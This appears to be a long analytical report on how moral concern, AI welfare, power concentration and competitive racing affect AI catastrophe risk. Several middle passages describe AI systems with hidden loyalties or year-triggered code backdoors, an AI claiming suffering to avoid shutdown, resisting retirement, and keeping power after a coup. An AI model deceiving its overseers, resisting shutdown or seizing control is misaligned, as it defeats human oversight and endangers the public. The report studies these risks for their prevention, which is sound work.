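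The same team ran the American and student replications. Coleman and colleagues did not repeat the comparison, but asked how much priority preventing extinction should get. When 251 Americans ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In a separate sample, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's top priority.

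Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. In a group of 1,000 Americans, they asked some to think first about a risk to a city of a million people, so that the size of a risk to everyone would be more obvious. The median probability of extinction at which participants would make preventing it the top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%. But their priorities barely changed when they had to choose between preventing extinction and things like healthcare. A training course in weighing probabilities against stakes didn't change priorities either.

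Neither experiment was designed to increase concern for future people, so the results don't rule out an effect of wider moral circles. But they are a reason not to assume that people who come to see extinction as worse will want the government to do more about it.

### Concern for future generations

Across five studies with 1,652 participants, *Moral Future-Thinking* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) found that people generally give future generations less moral standing than present ones. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly concern declines by having people rate seven statements about generations living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now. Most people's concern fell with distance, but about 20% expressed high concern for every generation.

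People more concerned about future generations were also more likely to think extinction would be bad, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.39 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation between concern for future generations and worry about extinction was 0.41 to 0.50 for extinction caused by climate change, but at most 0.25 for nuclear war and 0.17 for asteroids. A correlation of 0.25 means that concern for future generations accounts for only about 6% of the differences between people in worry about nuclear war.

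Even these figures may overstate the support for the theory. One of the seven statements used to measure concern about future generations is "it is important that we reduce existential and extinction risks to humanity". Agreeing with it raises a person's score, so some of the correlation between that score and attitudes to extinction is built into the measure.

The answers also depend on the order of the questions. In an earlier version, people who were asked first about the generation 10,000 years away rated their concern for it at 6.05 out of 7, about the same as the 6.10 given by people asked first about the generation 100 years away. Concern for the distant generation was lower, about 5.5, among people who had already rated a nearer one.

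Much of the evidence on policy comes from research on climate change. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, for example, reports a strong correlation between altruism towards future generations and support for costly climate policies. The link is probably weaker for AI. Most of the harm from climate change will fall on people who are young or not yet born, but an AI catastrophe could kill today's voters, so even selfish voters have a reason to prevent it.

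Feeling responsible for future people doesn't always lead to action. *Responsibility to future generations* describes an experiment that tested five ways of increasing this feeling, such as writing a letter or thinking about one's legacy. All five worked, though the effects were mostly small, and only the letter increased donations to charity.

### Scoring a moral circle

The most widely used measure is the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Participants place each of 30 entities in one of four zones (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018, *Moral expansiveness short form*). The entities, three from each of ten groups, range from family and foreigners to murderers, chickens and coral reefs. An entity scores 3 in the inner circle, 2 in the outer circle, 1 on the fringes of moral concern and 0 outside it, so the total lies between 0 and 90.

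Suppose Ana puts her family, her compatriots, people she admires, marginalised people and outsiders in the inner circle, and leaves everything else out. Her 15 entities earn 3 points each, for a score of 45. Ben also scores 45 by putting his family and all the animals, plants and natural places in the inner circle, and leaving out every other human. Ana would presumably be horrified by human extinction, but Ben might think it was good for nature.

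Real people do differ in this way, though less starkly. *Moral expansiveness around the world* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which some people valued nature above human outsiders and others did the reverse, a difference the total score hides. The standard list also omits future people and AI systems, two of the groups that matter most here.

The scale predicts behaviour modestly at best. Its correlation with willingness to die for others, measured by a hypothetical choice involving an evil dictator, was 0.24.

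Kirkland and colleagues gave the scale to more than 6,000 people, mostly young, at universities around the world. The average score was 46, and only about 4% of the variation was between countries. This weakens the claim that moral concern is an important societal condition, because if countries hardly differ in it, it can't explain much of the difference in how they handle AI. However, students may be more alike across countries than whole populations are, and the few people who run AI companies could be very different from the average in any country. People who trusted others more also had wider moral circles, so mistrust may partly explain why some people's circles are narrow.

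### Does concern for some crowd out concern for others?

The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority), argues in a Farsight article that longtermism "minimises and trivialises current-day suffering". If so, a society might extend its moral concern to future people while neglecting the poor.

Surveys mostly suggest that people who care more about distant or future people do not care less about those closer to them. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) found that people who endorse longtermism also cared more than the general population about present generations, outsiders and nature. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* reports that people in China who identified strongly with humanity expressed more concern for distant people and no less for their families.

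Survey respondents can say they care about everyone without giving anything up, but a government has a limited budget. Anthis and Paez accept that each member of a larger moral circle may get a smaller share of resources. They reply that, historically, societies have wrongly excluded groups far more often than they have wrongly included them. This is a good reason to include more beings, but it doesn't show how a government should divide its money between them.

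### Concern for AI systems

Some people already include AI in their moral circles. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, tracks this in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In the 2023 survey, one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure or suffering, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Yet 69% supported a ban on creating sentient AI, so people can evidently worry about the welfare of such systems and still not want them to exist.

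*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) assesses how well 30 countries and the European Union are prepared for the possibility of sentient AI. It scores each out of 100 in six categories and combines the scores using fixed weights.

| Category | Weight | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy environment | 20% | 38 |
| Professional readiness | 20% | 17 |
| Institutional engagement | 15% | 20 |
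| Research environment | 15% | 50 |
| Public discourse | 15% | 24 |
| Adaptive capacity | 15% | 50 |

Britain came first with 49, followed by the European Union with 46.75 and the United States with 45.25. China scored 29.35, Turkey came last with 14.25, and the average was 33. Everywhere, research was ahead of the professions, such as law and medicine, that might have to deal with claims of AI suffering.

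The scores are rough. Language models produced them and advisers reviewed them, but nobody scored the countries independently. Across repeated runs, the score for the Netherlands ranged from 30 to 50. The published totals also don't quite match the category scores. Applying the weights to the American category scores gives 43.5, which would put the United States just behind Japan. Rost attributes such gaps to rounding, but rounding each category to a whole number can change the total by at most half a point.

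The index also measures institutions rather than moral concern, so a high score shows that a country could respond to evidence of AI suffering, but not that it would want to. China, for example, gets credit for its AI ethics committees, although they deal mainly with security, competitiveness and social stability.

Concern for AI systems may also conflict with keeping them under human control. Safety researchers restrict AI systems, monitor them, deceive them in tests, retrain them and shut them down. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued in a 2025 paper that many of these measures would raise serious ethical questions if the systems had interests of their own, and that there is a moderately strong tension between AI safety and AI welfare. A dangerous system could exploit people's concern by claiming that it was suffering and that switching it off would be murder, and some people would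 probably believe it, given how persuasive AI already is.

Caring about a being doesn't require giving it power, however. Parents and vets often override the wishes of the children and animals they care for. Some measures may both protect AI systems' interests and reduce the risk of catastrophe. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models after retiring them. This makes retirement less final, which might make a model less likely to resist it.

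Legal rights are a bigger danger, especially the right not to be switched off or to own property. If a government granted such rights by mistake, AI systems might use them to gain influence and prevent anyone from revoking them. While nobody knows whether these systems feel anything, protections that a government can withdraw are safer than permanent rights.

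## How does concentration of power affect the risk?

A society's moral circle protects people only if its decision-makers share it. When only a few people hold power, the risk depends heavily on what they want and how good their judgement is.

The case against concentrated power combines three claims that people often conflate. Advanced AI could let a small group seize power it doesn't now have. Leaders whom nobody can block may make disastrous mistakes, even with good intentions. And a malevolent person can do more harm the more power they have. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help to overthrow a government can still accept the other two claims, which have a long history.

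### How AI could help a small group seize power

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Even people who command an army need its members to obey, and every soldier, clerk or engineer who refuses makes it harder to seize power.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that leaders are currently held back by their need for the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and that AI could remove this safeguard by doing those people's work. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extends the point to other large projects. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. A group with a large enough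 AI workforce could attempt something on that scale without convincing anyone that it was a good idea.

The risk then depends largely on whom the AI systems obey. An army could openly train its systems to follow the head of state instead of the law, as long as no one with authority objected when it commissioned them. A human soldier can refuse an illegal order, but these systems would carry it out.

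Someone inside an AI company might also train a model to behave normally while secretly serving that person's interests. If the model then helped to build its successors, it could pass this hidden loyalty on to them, and a government might eventually buy systems that were loyal to someone else.

Researchers have tested parts of this idea. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Loyalty to a person would be harder to instil, since the model would have to work out which actions served that person. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find a hidden objective in a model. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed.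 This suggests that outside inspectors could easily miss a hidden loyalty if the company gave them access only to the finished product.

Exclusive access to the best systems would make such loyalties harder to detect. AI companies already use some models internally without releasing them. If one company's systems learned to do AI research, each generation could help build the next, and the company might get so far ahead that nobody outside had the tools to check its work. A few executives, or the officials who supervised them, could then direct the equivalent of millions of skilled workers.

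A group might also become so rich that it wouldn't need a coup. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of the world's output and, because it has the best AI, grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. It would produce more than half of the world's output after five years and 99% after about 25. 80,000 Hours calls this "outgrowing the world" and says it is speculative. Long before the 25 years were up, other countries could copy the technology, refuse to trade or go to war.

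People might not notice any of this in time to resist. In 80,000 Hours' fictional example, an American president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. The government's economic models, which run on one company's systems, predict collapse if the merger is blocked. When voters ask their own AI advisers, most of which come from the same two companies, they hear that the merger is in the national interest, and the president's proposal fails. Nobody uses force, so there is no obvious moment for anyone to refuse an order.

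### Would it work, and would it last?

Mature democracies almost never suffer coups, and people who hold power today would fight to keep it. AI might also spread power more widely if competition keeps giving ordinary customers access to very good systems.

Anyone using AI to seize a country would have to trust the AI to hand over control afterward. If developers can't reliably control their systems' goals, the AI might keep power instead. That risk could deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might still give an army to a system that nobody can control, and the attempted human takeover could end as an AI takeover.

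AI systems could act as a check on their owners. 80,000 Hours suggests training them to follow the law and refuse to help with power grabs, so that a plotter would face refusals from AI systems as well as from soldiers. This protection would last only as long as the plotter couldn't retrain the systems.

The argument is more convincing about the direction of the effect than its size. Each job that AI takes over in an army or a ministry leaves one fewer person who can refuse orders. But nobody knows how many such people a democracy needs, and there is no historical case in which they disappeared.

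A successful seizure of power might be unusually hard to reverse. Strikes would achieve little if machines did the work, AI systems could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler died, and a worldwide regime would have no foreign enemies to defeat it. Toby Ord counts permanent tyranny of this kind as an existential catastrophe.

Life under concentrated power might be comfortable, because AI could make everyone rich and a ruler with nothing to fear would have less reason to silence critics. 80,000 Hours gives these arguments some weight but doesn't find them very persuasive. A completely secure ruler would also have no reason to stay kind once other people's interests became inconvenient.

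### Mistakes that nobody can stop

During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests because they were afraid to report bad ones, and the state took grain based on the false figures. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao Zedong a letter criticising the policy. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against other critics. The famine killed tens of millions of people.

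Mao is also a standard example of a malevolent leader, so it is hard to tell how much of the famine under him came from bad judgement and how much from bad character. But subordinates would also hide bad news from a well-meaning ruler if earlier messengers had lost their jobs. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. Journalists report the hunger, and governments that ignore it lose elections.

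The same thing could happen on a smaller scale in an AI company whose chief executive decides alone when to release a model. Even a clever and sincere executive might misjudge a strange test result. If the board, the regulator and the staff cannot stop the release, the company has only one chance to get the decision right.

Giving more people the power to block decisions also lets them block good ones. If several bodies must agree before a company may release a model, any one of them can stop a reckless release, but if the same bodies must agree before a government may halt a dangerous project, any one of them can keep it going. The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the bodies disagree, and AI development usually continues. A country could therefore have many checks on its government and very few on the companies inside it.

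### Malevolent leaders

Hendrycks and Woodside's worry about malevolent people in power owes a good deal to an earlier essay. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe malevolence using four traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad:

- Machiavellianism, which means manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends, with little interest in morality;
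- narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration;
- psychopathy, which combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness and impulsiveness;
- sadism, or taking pleasure in other people's suffering.

The traits tend to occur together, and everyone has them to some degree. Many people flatter their boss or enjoy a rival's embarrassment. Althaus and Baumann are concerned with people who have the traits to an extreme degree, and they count Hitler, Stalin and Mao among them. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and repeatedly turned on former friends.

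They argue that such a person would make an AI catastrophe more likely in several ways. People high in these traits take more risks, so one who ran an AI project might ignore warnings and skip precautions. Such people are also more willing to make threats, which makes conflicts more likely to escalate. And a dictator who controlled advanced AI might never lose power, so any cruelty could continue indefinitely.

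Concentration of power determines how much one malevolent person can do. Suppose that 3% of people who reach high office are highly malevolent. If one person rules, there is a 3% chance that the ruler is malevolent. If five people rule by majority vote, at least three of them would have to be malevolent to take control, and the chance of that is about 1 in 3,900. This assumes that the five are independent, which Soviet history makes hard to believe. Stalin began as one member of a collective leadership and removed the others one by one.

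It is uncertain how often malevolent people rise to positions of great power. Althaus and Baumann list dictators who showed malevolent traits, such as Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot, but the list leaves out malevolent people who never gained power. They acknowledge that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm.

There is less systematic evidence, and most of it comes from business. In 2010, Paul Babiak and colleagues assessed 203 managers whom their companies had picked for development programmes, so the sample was not random. About 4% (eight people) passed the usual threshold for psychopathy, compared with perhaps 1% of the general population. The high scorers tended to get good ratings for charisma and presentation but poor ones for performance. In 2019, Karen Landay and colleagues combined many studies and found only a weak tendency for people with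 psychopathic traits to become leaders.

Some psychopathic traits may help people lead well. When Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues had experts rate American presidents, the bold and fearless ones were rated as better presidents. Boldness raises scores on many psychopathy tests, so a high score doesn't always mean that someone wants to hurt people.

On this evidence, malevolent people are probably somewhat more common among leaders than elsewhere. The concern rests on how much damage a few such leaders have done, since the difference in frequency is too small to explain it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* concludes that it is unclear how large the problem is compared with others, and that very few people have worked on it.

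### Testing people who want to hide

One response is to test candidates for powerful jobs, but they can lie in the usual questionnaires and interviews.

Questionnaires work fairly well when people have little to gain by lying. In 2018, Morten Moshagen and colleagues proposed that a single "dark factor" underlies the various traits, and they later developed questionnaires to measure it. The factor is roughly a willingness to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense, along with beliefs that justify doing so. People can be surprisingly frank in their answers. Among more than 37,000 respondents, over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant suffering with them.

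A candidate to run a country or an AI company would presumably not admit to malevolent traits on a test. Scott Birkeland and colleagues found in 2006 that ordinary job applicants rated themselves as more conscientious and emotionally stable than non-applicants did, by nearly half a standard deviation on each trait. A skilled manipulator with more at stake could distort their answers further. The test would then mainly identify malevolent people who answered carelessly and people who were honest about their faults.

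Research on psychopathy has a similar weakness, because much of what psychologists know about it comes from prisoners, who by definition got caught. One standard checklist includes impulsiveness and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann point out that a cruel and manipulative person with excellent self-control would score lower on it but be more dangerous.

Even a good screening test can reject mostly innocent people when few candidates are malevolent. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidates are highly malevolent, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 24 malevolent people and 97 others, so four out of five people it rejects are innocent. Still, only 0.7% of those who pass are malevolent, compared with 3% of all candidates. If the malevolent candidates learn to cheat so well that the test catches only 20% of them, the figure among those who pass is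 2.7%, so the test barely helps.

Althaus and Baumann would like measures that are harder to fake. Former colleagues could rate a candidate, but a charming manipulator may have fooled or bribed them. Investigators could look into the candidate's past, as they already do for top-secret security clearances. Brain scans might one day show whether someone enjoys seeing others in pain, but the science isn't close to that, and rejecting people for their brains instead of their conduct would be hard to defend.

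If there were a trusted test for psychopathy, governments would also be tempted to misuse it, and would probably have some of their opponents falsely and officially labeled psychopaths. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and locked them in hospitals.

### Personalities or institutions?

Many scholars would object that institutions and ideologies explain atrocities better than leaders' personalities do. The political scientist Barbara Harff studied 126 civil wars and regime collapses between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. Her statistical model classified about three-quarters of the cases correctly without any information about the leader's character. It used six features of the countries, including autocratic government, earlier genocides and an ideology that excluded part of the population.

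Althaus and Baumann accept much of this. They think extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than individual personalities, and that unstable countries favour ruthless people because anyone reluctant to betray or murder is at a disadvantage. Holding power may also make people worse. But they reply that leaders with similar ideologies have behaved very differently. For example, Khrushchev and Gorbachev shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism and killed far fewer people.

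Better evidence that individuals matter comes from economics. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) compared growth before and after 57 national leaders died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths is close to random, so a change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. They found clear effects after the deaths of autocrats and none that they could detect after the deaths of democratic leaders. The study measured economic growth, not atrocities, but its results fit both the view that leaders' personalities matter and the view that institutions determine how much they matter.

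Limits on any leader's power reduce the danger from malevolent people without anyone having to identify them. They also help against leaders who are mistaken or whom power has corrupted since their appointment, problems that even a perfect personality test would do little about.

### Counting who controls AI

To know whether AI is becoming more concentrated, someone has to measure it. Economists often use the Herfindahl index, which squares each company's percentage share of a market and adds up the results. For five developers with shares of 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10%, it is

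40² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 10² = 2,650

If the two largest merge, it becomes

65² + 15² + 10² + 10² = 4,650

Squaring the market shares gives extra weight to large companies, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. Here that number falls from 3.8 to 2.2, although the merger removes only one company. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800.

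Computing power is a natural thing to measure for AI, because developers need it for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five developers were using in December 2025, expressed as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Developer | Computing power used | 90% range | Share of the five |
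|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

These shares give an index of about 2,220, the same as 4.5 companies of equal size would give. If Google DeepMind's share were at the top of its range and the others were at their central estimates, the index would be about 2,450. The group is highly concentrated under the merger guidelines in both cases.

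The result depends heavily on which companies are included. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) so far covers only the largest American developers and leaves out Chinese ones. Most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to other uses, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The five developers would then use about 31% of the total. If thousands of small users shared the rest, the index for all AI computing would be only about 210. This lower figure is more relevant to who can run AI at all, while the index for the five developers alone is more relevant to who can build the most dangerous systems.

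Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 63% of the world's total in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The location of computing power also matters, because a government can seize or regulate what is on its territory. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

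### What market shares leave out

The Herfindahl index treats companies as independent rivals, but AI companies are not independent. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google is one of Anthropic's main suppliers and also owns a direct competitor, Google DeepMind. Anthropic's IPO filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). A supplier on that scale could seriously harm its customer by refusing to renew a lease.

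The index also doesn't measure who makes the decisions inside each company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the unusual arrangement in Anthropic's October 2026 filing. The public can buy shares with one vote each, but together these never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. A single share, held by a holding company that the seven founders own, carries the other 50.1% on almost everything. The founders keep this control even if they give away nearly all their money. They lose it only when the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

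A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board and gets no share of the profits. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Amazon and Google hold shares that have no voting rights except where the law requires it.

The Herfindahl index badly understates how concentrated power is in these votes. If millions of small investors hold the public's 49.9%, the index is 50.1², or about 2,510, slightly below the score for the five imaginary developers. Yet whenever a majority of the founders agree, nobody else's vote can change the result. Game theorists instead measure power by counting how often each voter could change the outcome. By that measure, the founders' share has all the power in an ordinary shareholder vote.

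The trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On this reading, the trust would run the company once enough founders had left. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

Founder control might make Anthropic safer, because shareholders who want faster growth cannot force the founders to release a model, but shareholders also cannot stop them from releasing one. Similar arrangements are common in the industry. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at Meta while owning less than 15% of its shares, and SpaceX gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it went public in June 2026.

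Formal votes don't always settle the matter, however. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had the right to do. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The staff had no legal power over the decision, but they had influence because the company couldn't run without them. They will lose that influence if AI takes over most of their work.

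Governments have powers over companies that don't depend on owning shares in them. They can ban exports, cancel contracts or, in an emergency, take control of a business. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that in 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, used two supply-chain laws to sanction Anthropic. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled in August that the government's supply-chain designation of the company was unlawful retaliation. The ruling showed that a court could still block the government, a limit on its power that counting AI companies would not reveal.

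The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg measures checks of this kind in most countries. Its index of judicial constraints on the executive combines experts' answers about whether the government respects the constitution, whether it obeys court rulings and how independent the courts are. A second index covers whether the legislature questions and investigates the government, and whether opposition parties and watchdogs can do so. Several experts usually answer each question, and a statistical model adjusts for some being stricter than others. Each country gets a score between 0 and 1 on each index.

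These scores depend on expert opinion. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little global decline in democracy using more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, and argued that experts may simply have become more pessimistic. V-Dem also measures checks on governments, not companies, so a country could score well even if it has an AI company whose founders answer to nobody unless they break a law.

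It would help to assess concentration of power one decision at a time. For the release of a powerful model, one could list everyone with both the legal right and the practical ability to stop it, which might include the board, a regulator, a court or the company that owns the chips. A short list would indicate concentrated power even in an industry with many competitors.

### The case for some concentration

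Having fewer developers could make some catastrophes less likely. Suppose each company with a dangerous model has a 2% chance per year of losing it to thieves. With five such companies, the chance that thieves steal at least one model in a given year is nearly 10%, compared with 2% for a single company. The real difference would probably be smaller, because every thief would target the same company. However, that company could concentrate its spending on guarding its model.

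Concentration also makes oversight easier. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, which is worrying, but it means a regulator has to ask only a few companies to find out where developers are training the largest models. If thousands of firms owned the chips, some would escape notice. A monopoly would also remove the pressure from rivals to cut corners, though the fight to become the monopolist might be dangerous.

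Concentrating power can raise or lower the risk, depending largely on whether people need one another's permission to act. Suppose three executives each have a 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If each runs a separate company with its own copy and can release it alone, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If one of them controls the only copy, the chance of release is 20%. If all three must approve the release, the chance is 0.2³, or 0.8%. In practice their errors would not be fully independent, so the last figure is too low, but the order would stay the same.

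Power can therefore be widely shared even when there are few developers, provided that many people can block what the developers do. 80,000 Hours recommends several measures that would help. Independent auditors could check models for hidden loyalties. Legislators could get access to the best systems when general release would be unsafe, so that they don't have to rely on a company's account of what its systems can do. Stronger whistleblower protection would make it harder for executives to conspire.

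Each of these measures raises the question of who controls the people doing the checking. 80,000 Hours points out that closer government supervision makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials to do so. If only the president's staff can inspect a company's most capable models, they gain the exclusive access that made the company dangerous. Giving courts, opposition politicians and outside auditors the same access would make leaks somewhat more likely, but several groups could then notice a seizure of power and try to stop it.

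## Do competition and mistrust between developers raise the risk?

Even when no single developer dominates, several can endanger everyone if each fears losing to the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company that spends an extra month testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to support an international way of slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

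The signatories know the industry well, but their statement doesn't show how much danger competition adds. Researchers have tried to estimate this with mathematical models, and the best known is one of the simplest.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

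A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing. If it chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − d, so its payoff from overtaking is at most s − d. Its payoff from letting the leader win is s(1 − e). It therefore overtakes if

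s − d > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader can afford safety of d/e and no more, unless d/e is above 1, in which case it can be completely safe.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The chance of disaster falls to 50% if enmity is 0.4, and to zero if enmity is 0.2. The technology and the teams' abilities are the same in all three cases.

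To get an average, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best team's average lead over the next is 1/(n + 1). At e = 1 its safety equals its lead, so the average risk is

1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

or 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Extra teams make it more likely that someone is close behind the leader. At e = 0.4, the same model gives 35% for two teams and 60% for five.

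These figures are not forecasts. An enmity of 1 describes people who would as soon die as come second, and presumably few executives feel that way. But enmity needn't involve hatred. A purely commercial team has an enmity of 0.4 if second place is worth 60% as much to it as first.

### What the model takes for granted

The results depend on several assumptions:

- one team wins the whole race, and the highest score wins for certain;
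- precautions slow a team down;
- only the winner can cause a disaster;
- teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to one another afterwards;
- teams know how much risk they are taking.

The most important assumption behind the argument that competition raises the risk is that one winner takes everything. Today several AI companies sell competing models and customers can switch between them, so coming second is still valuable. This could change if AI takes over AI research, because a small lead might then grow until nobody could catch up. Companies that expect this have a reason to race now, even if they turn out to be wrong.

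*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states the assumption that artificial general intelligence is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. Some evidence supports this. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour took about 20% as much computing power as running them. It also said that securing its research systems had caused great cost and delay.

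Safety can also be good for business, since customers don't want a model that leaks their data or deletes their files. At a White House meeting in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The business incentive is plausible for failures that customers notice, but much less so for a rare catastrophe, which no customer will have seen before it happens.

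Competition can delay a release as well as hasten it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage leads companies to release AI too early, but that they may also wait to learn from a rival's mistakes.

The model is too optimistic because it accounts for how careful teams choose to be, but not for how a race shortens the time researchers have to discover which precautions work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing speeds up development and draws people and computing power away from safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

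### Can it be safer not to know?

Armstrong and colleagues use their model to compare teams that know every team's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know nobody's, including their own.

A team that knows nothing about the teams' capabilities, including its own, has the same chance of winning as any other. Cutting its precautions slightly would improve that chance, but would also add danger in the cases where it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting precautions. With two teams at enmity 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, a team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. If teams know everyone's capability, the leader has to cut precautions whenever a rival is close.

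The table shows the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. With a wider range of capability, skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

| Race | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, capability 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, capability 0 to 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, capability 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
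| Two teams, enmity 0.5, capability 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, complete ignorance is the safest state in every row, but learning about rivals as well as oneself can raise the risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. Their summary, that information increases the danger, is broader than these results support.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. In their version, a team whose score is ahead by g wins with probability

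1 / (1 + exp(−m × g))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. If g is 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 77% when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins, as in the original model. More luck usually makes a race safer, because cutting corners no longer buys certain victory.

Luck also affects whether information about rivals raises the risk. Teams that learn about their rivals may relax if the gap between them is large, or cut corners if it is small. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6.

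Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviets had four. Better information might have calmed that race. But in 1957, the launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that they were behind in space, and they sped up. These cases fit the theory, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and they provide more evidence about speed than about accidents.

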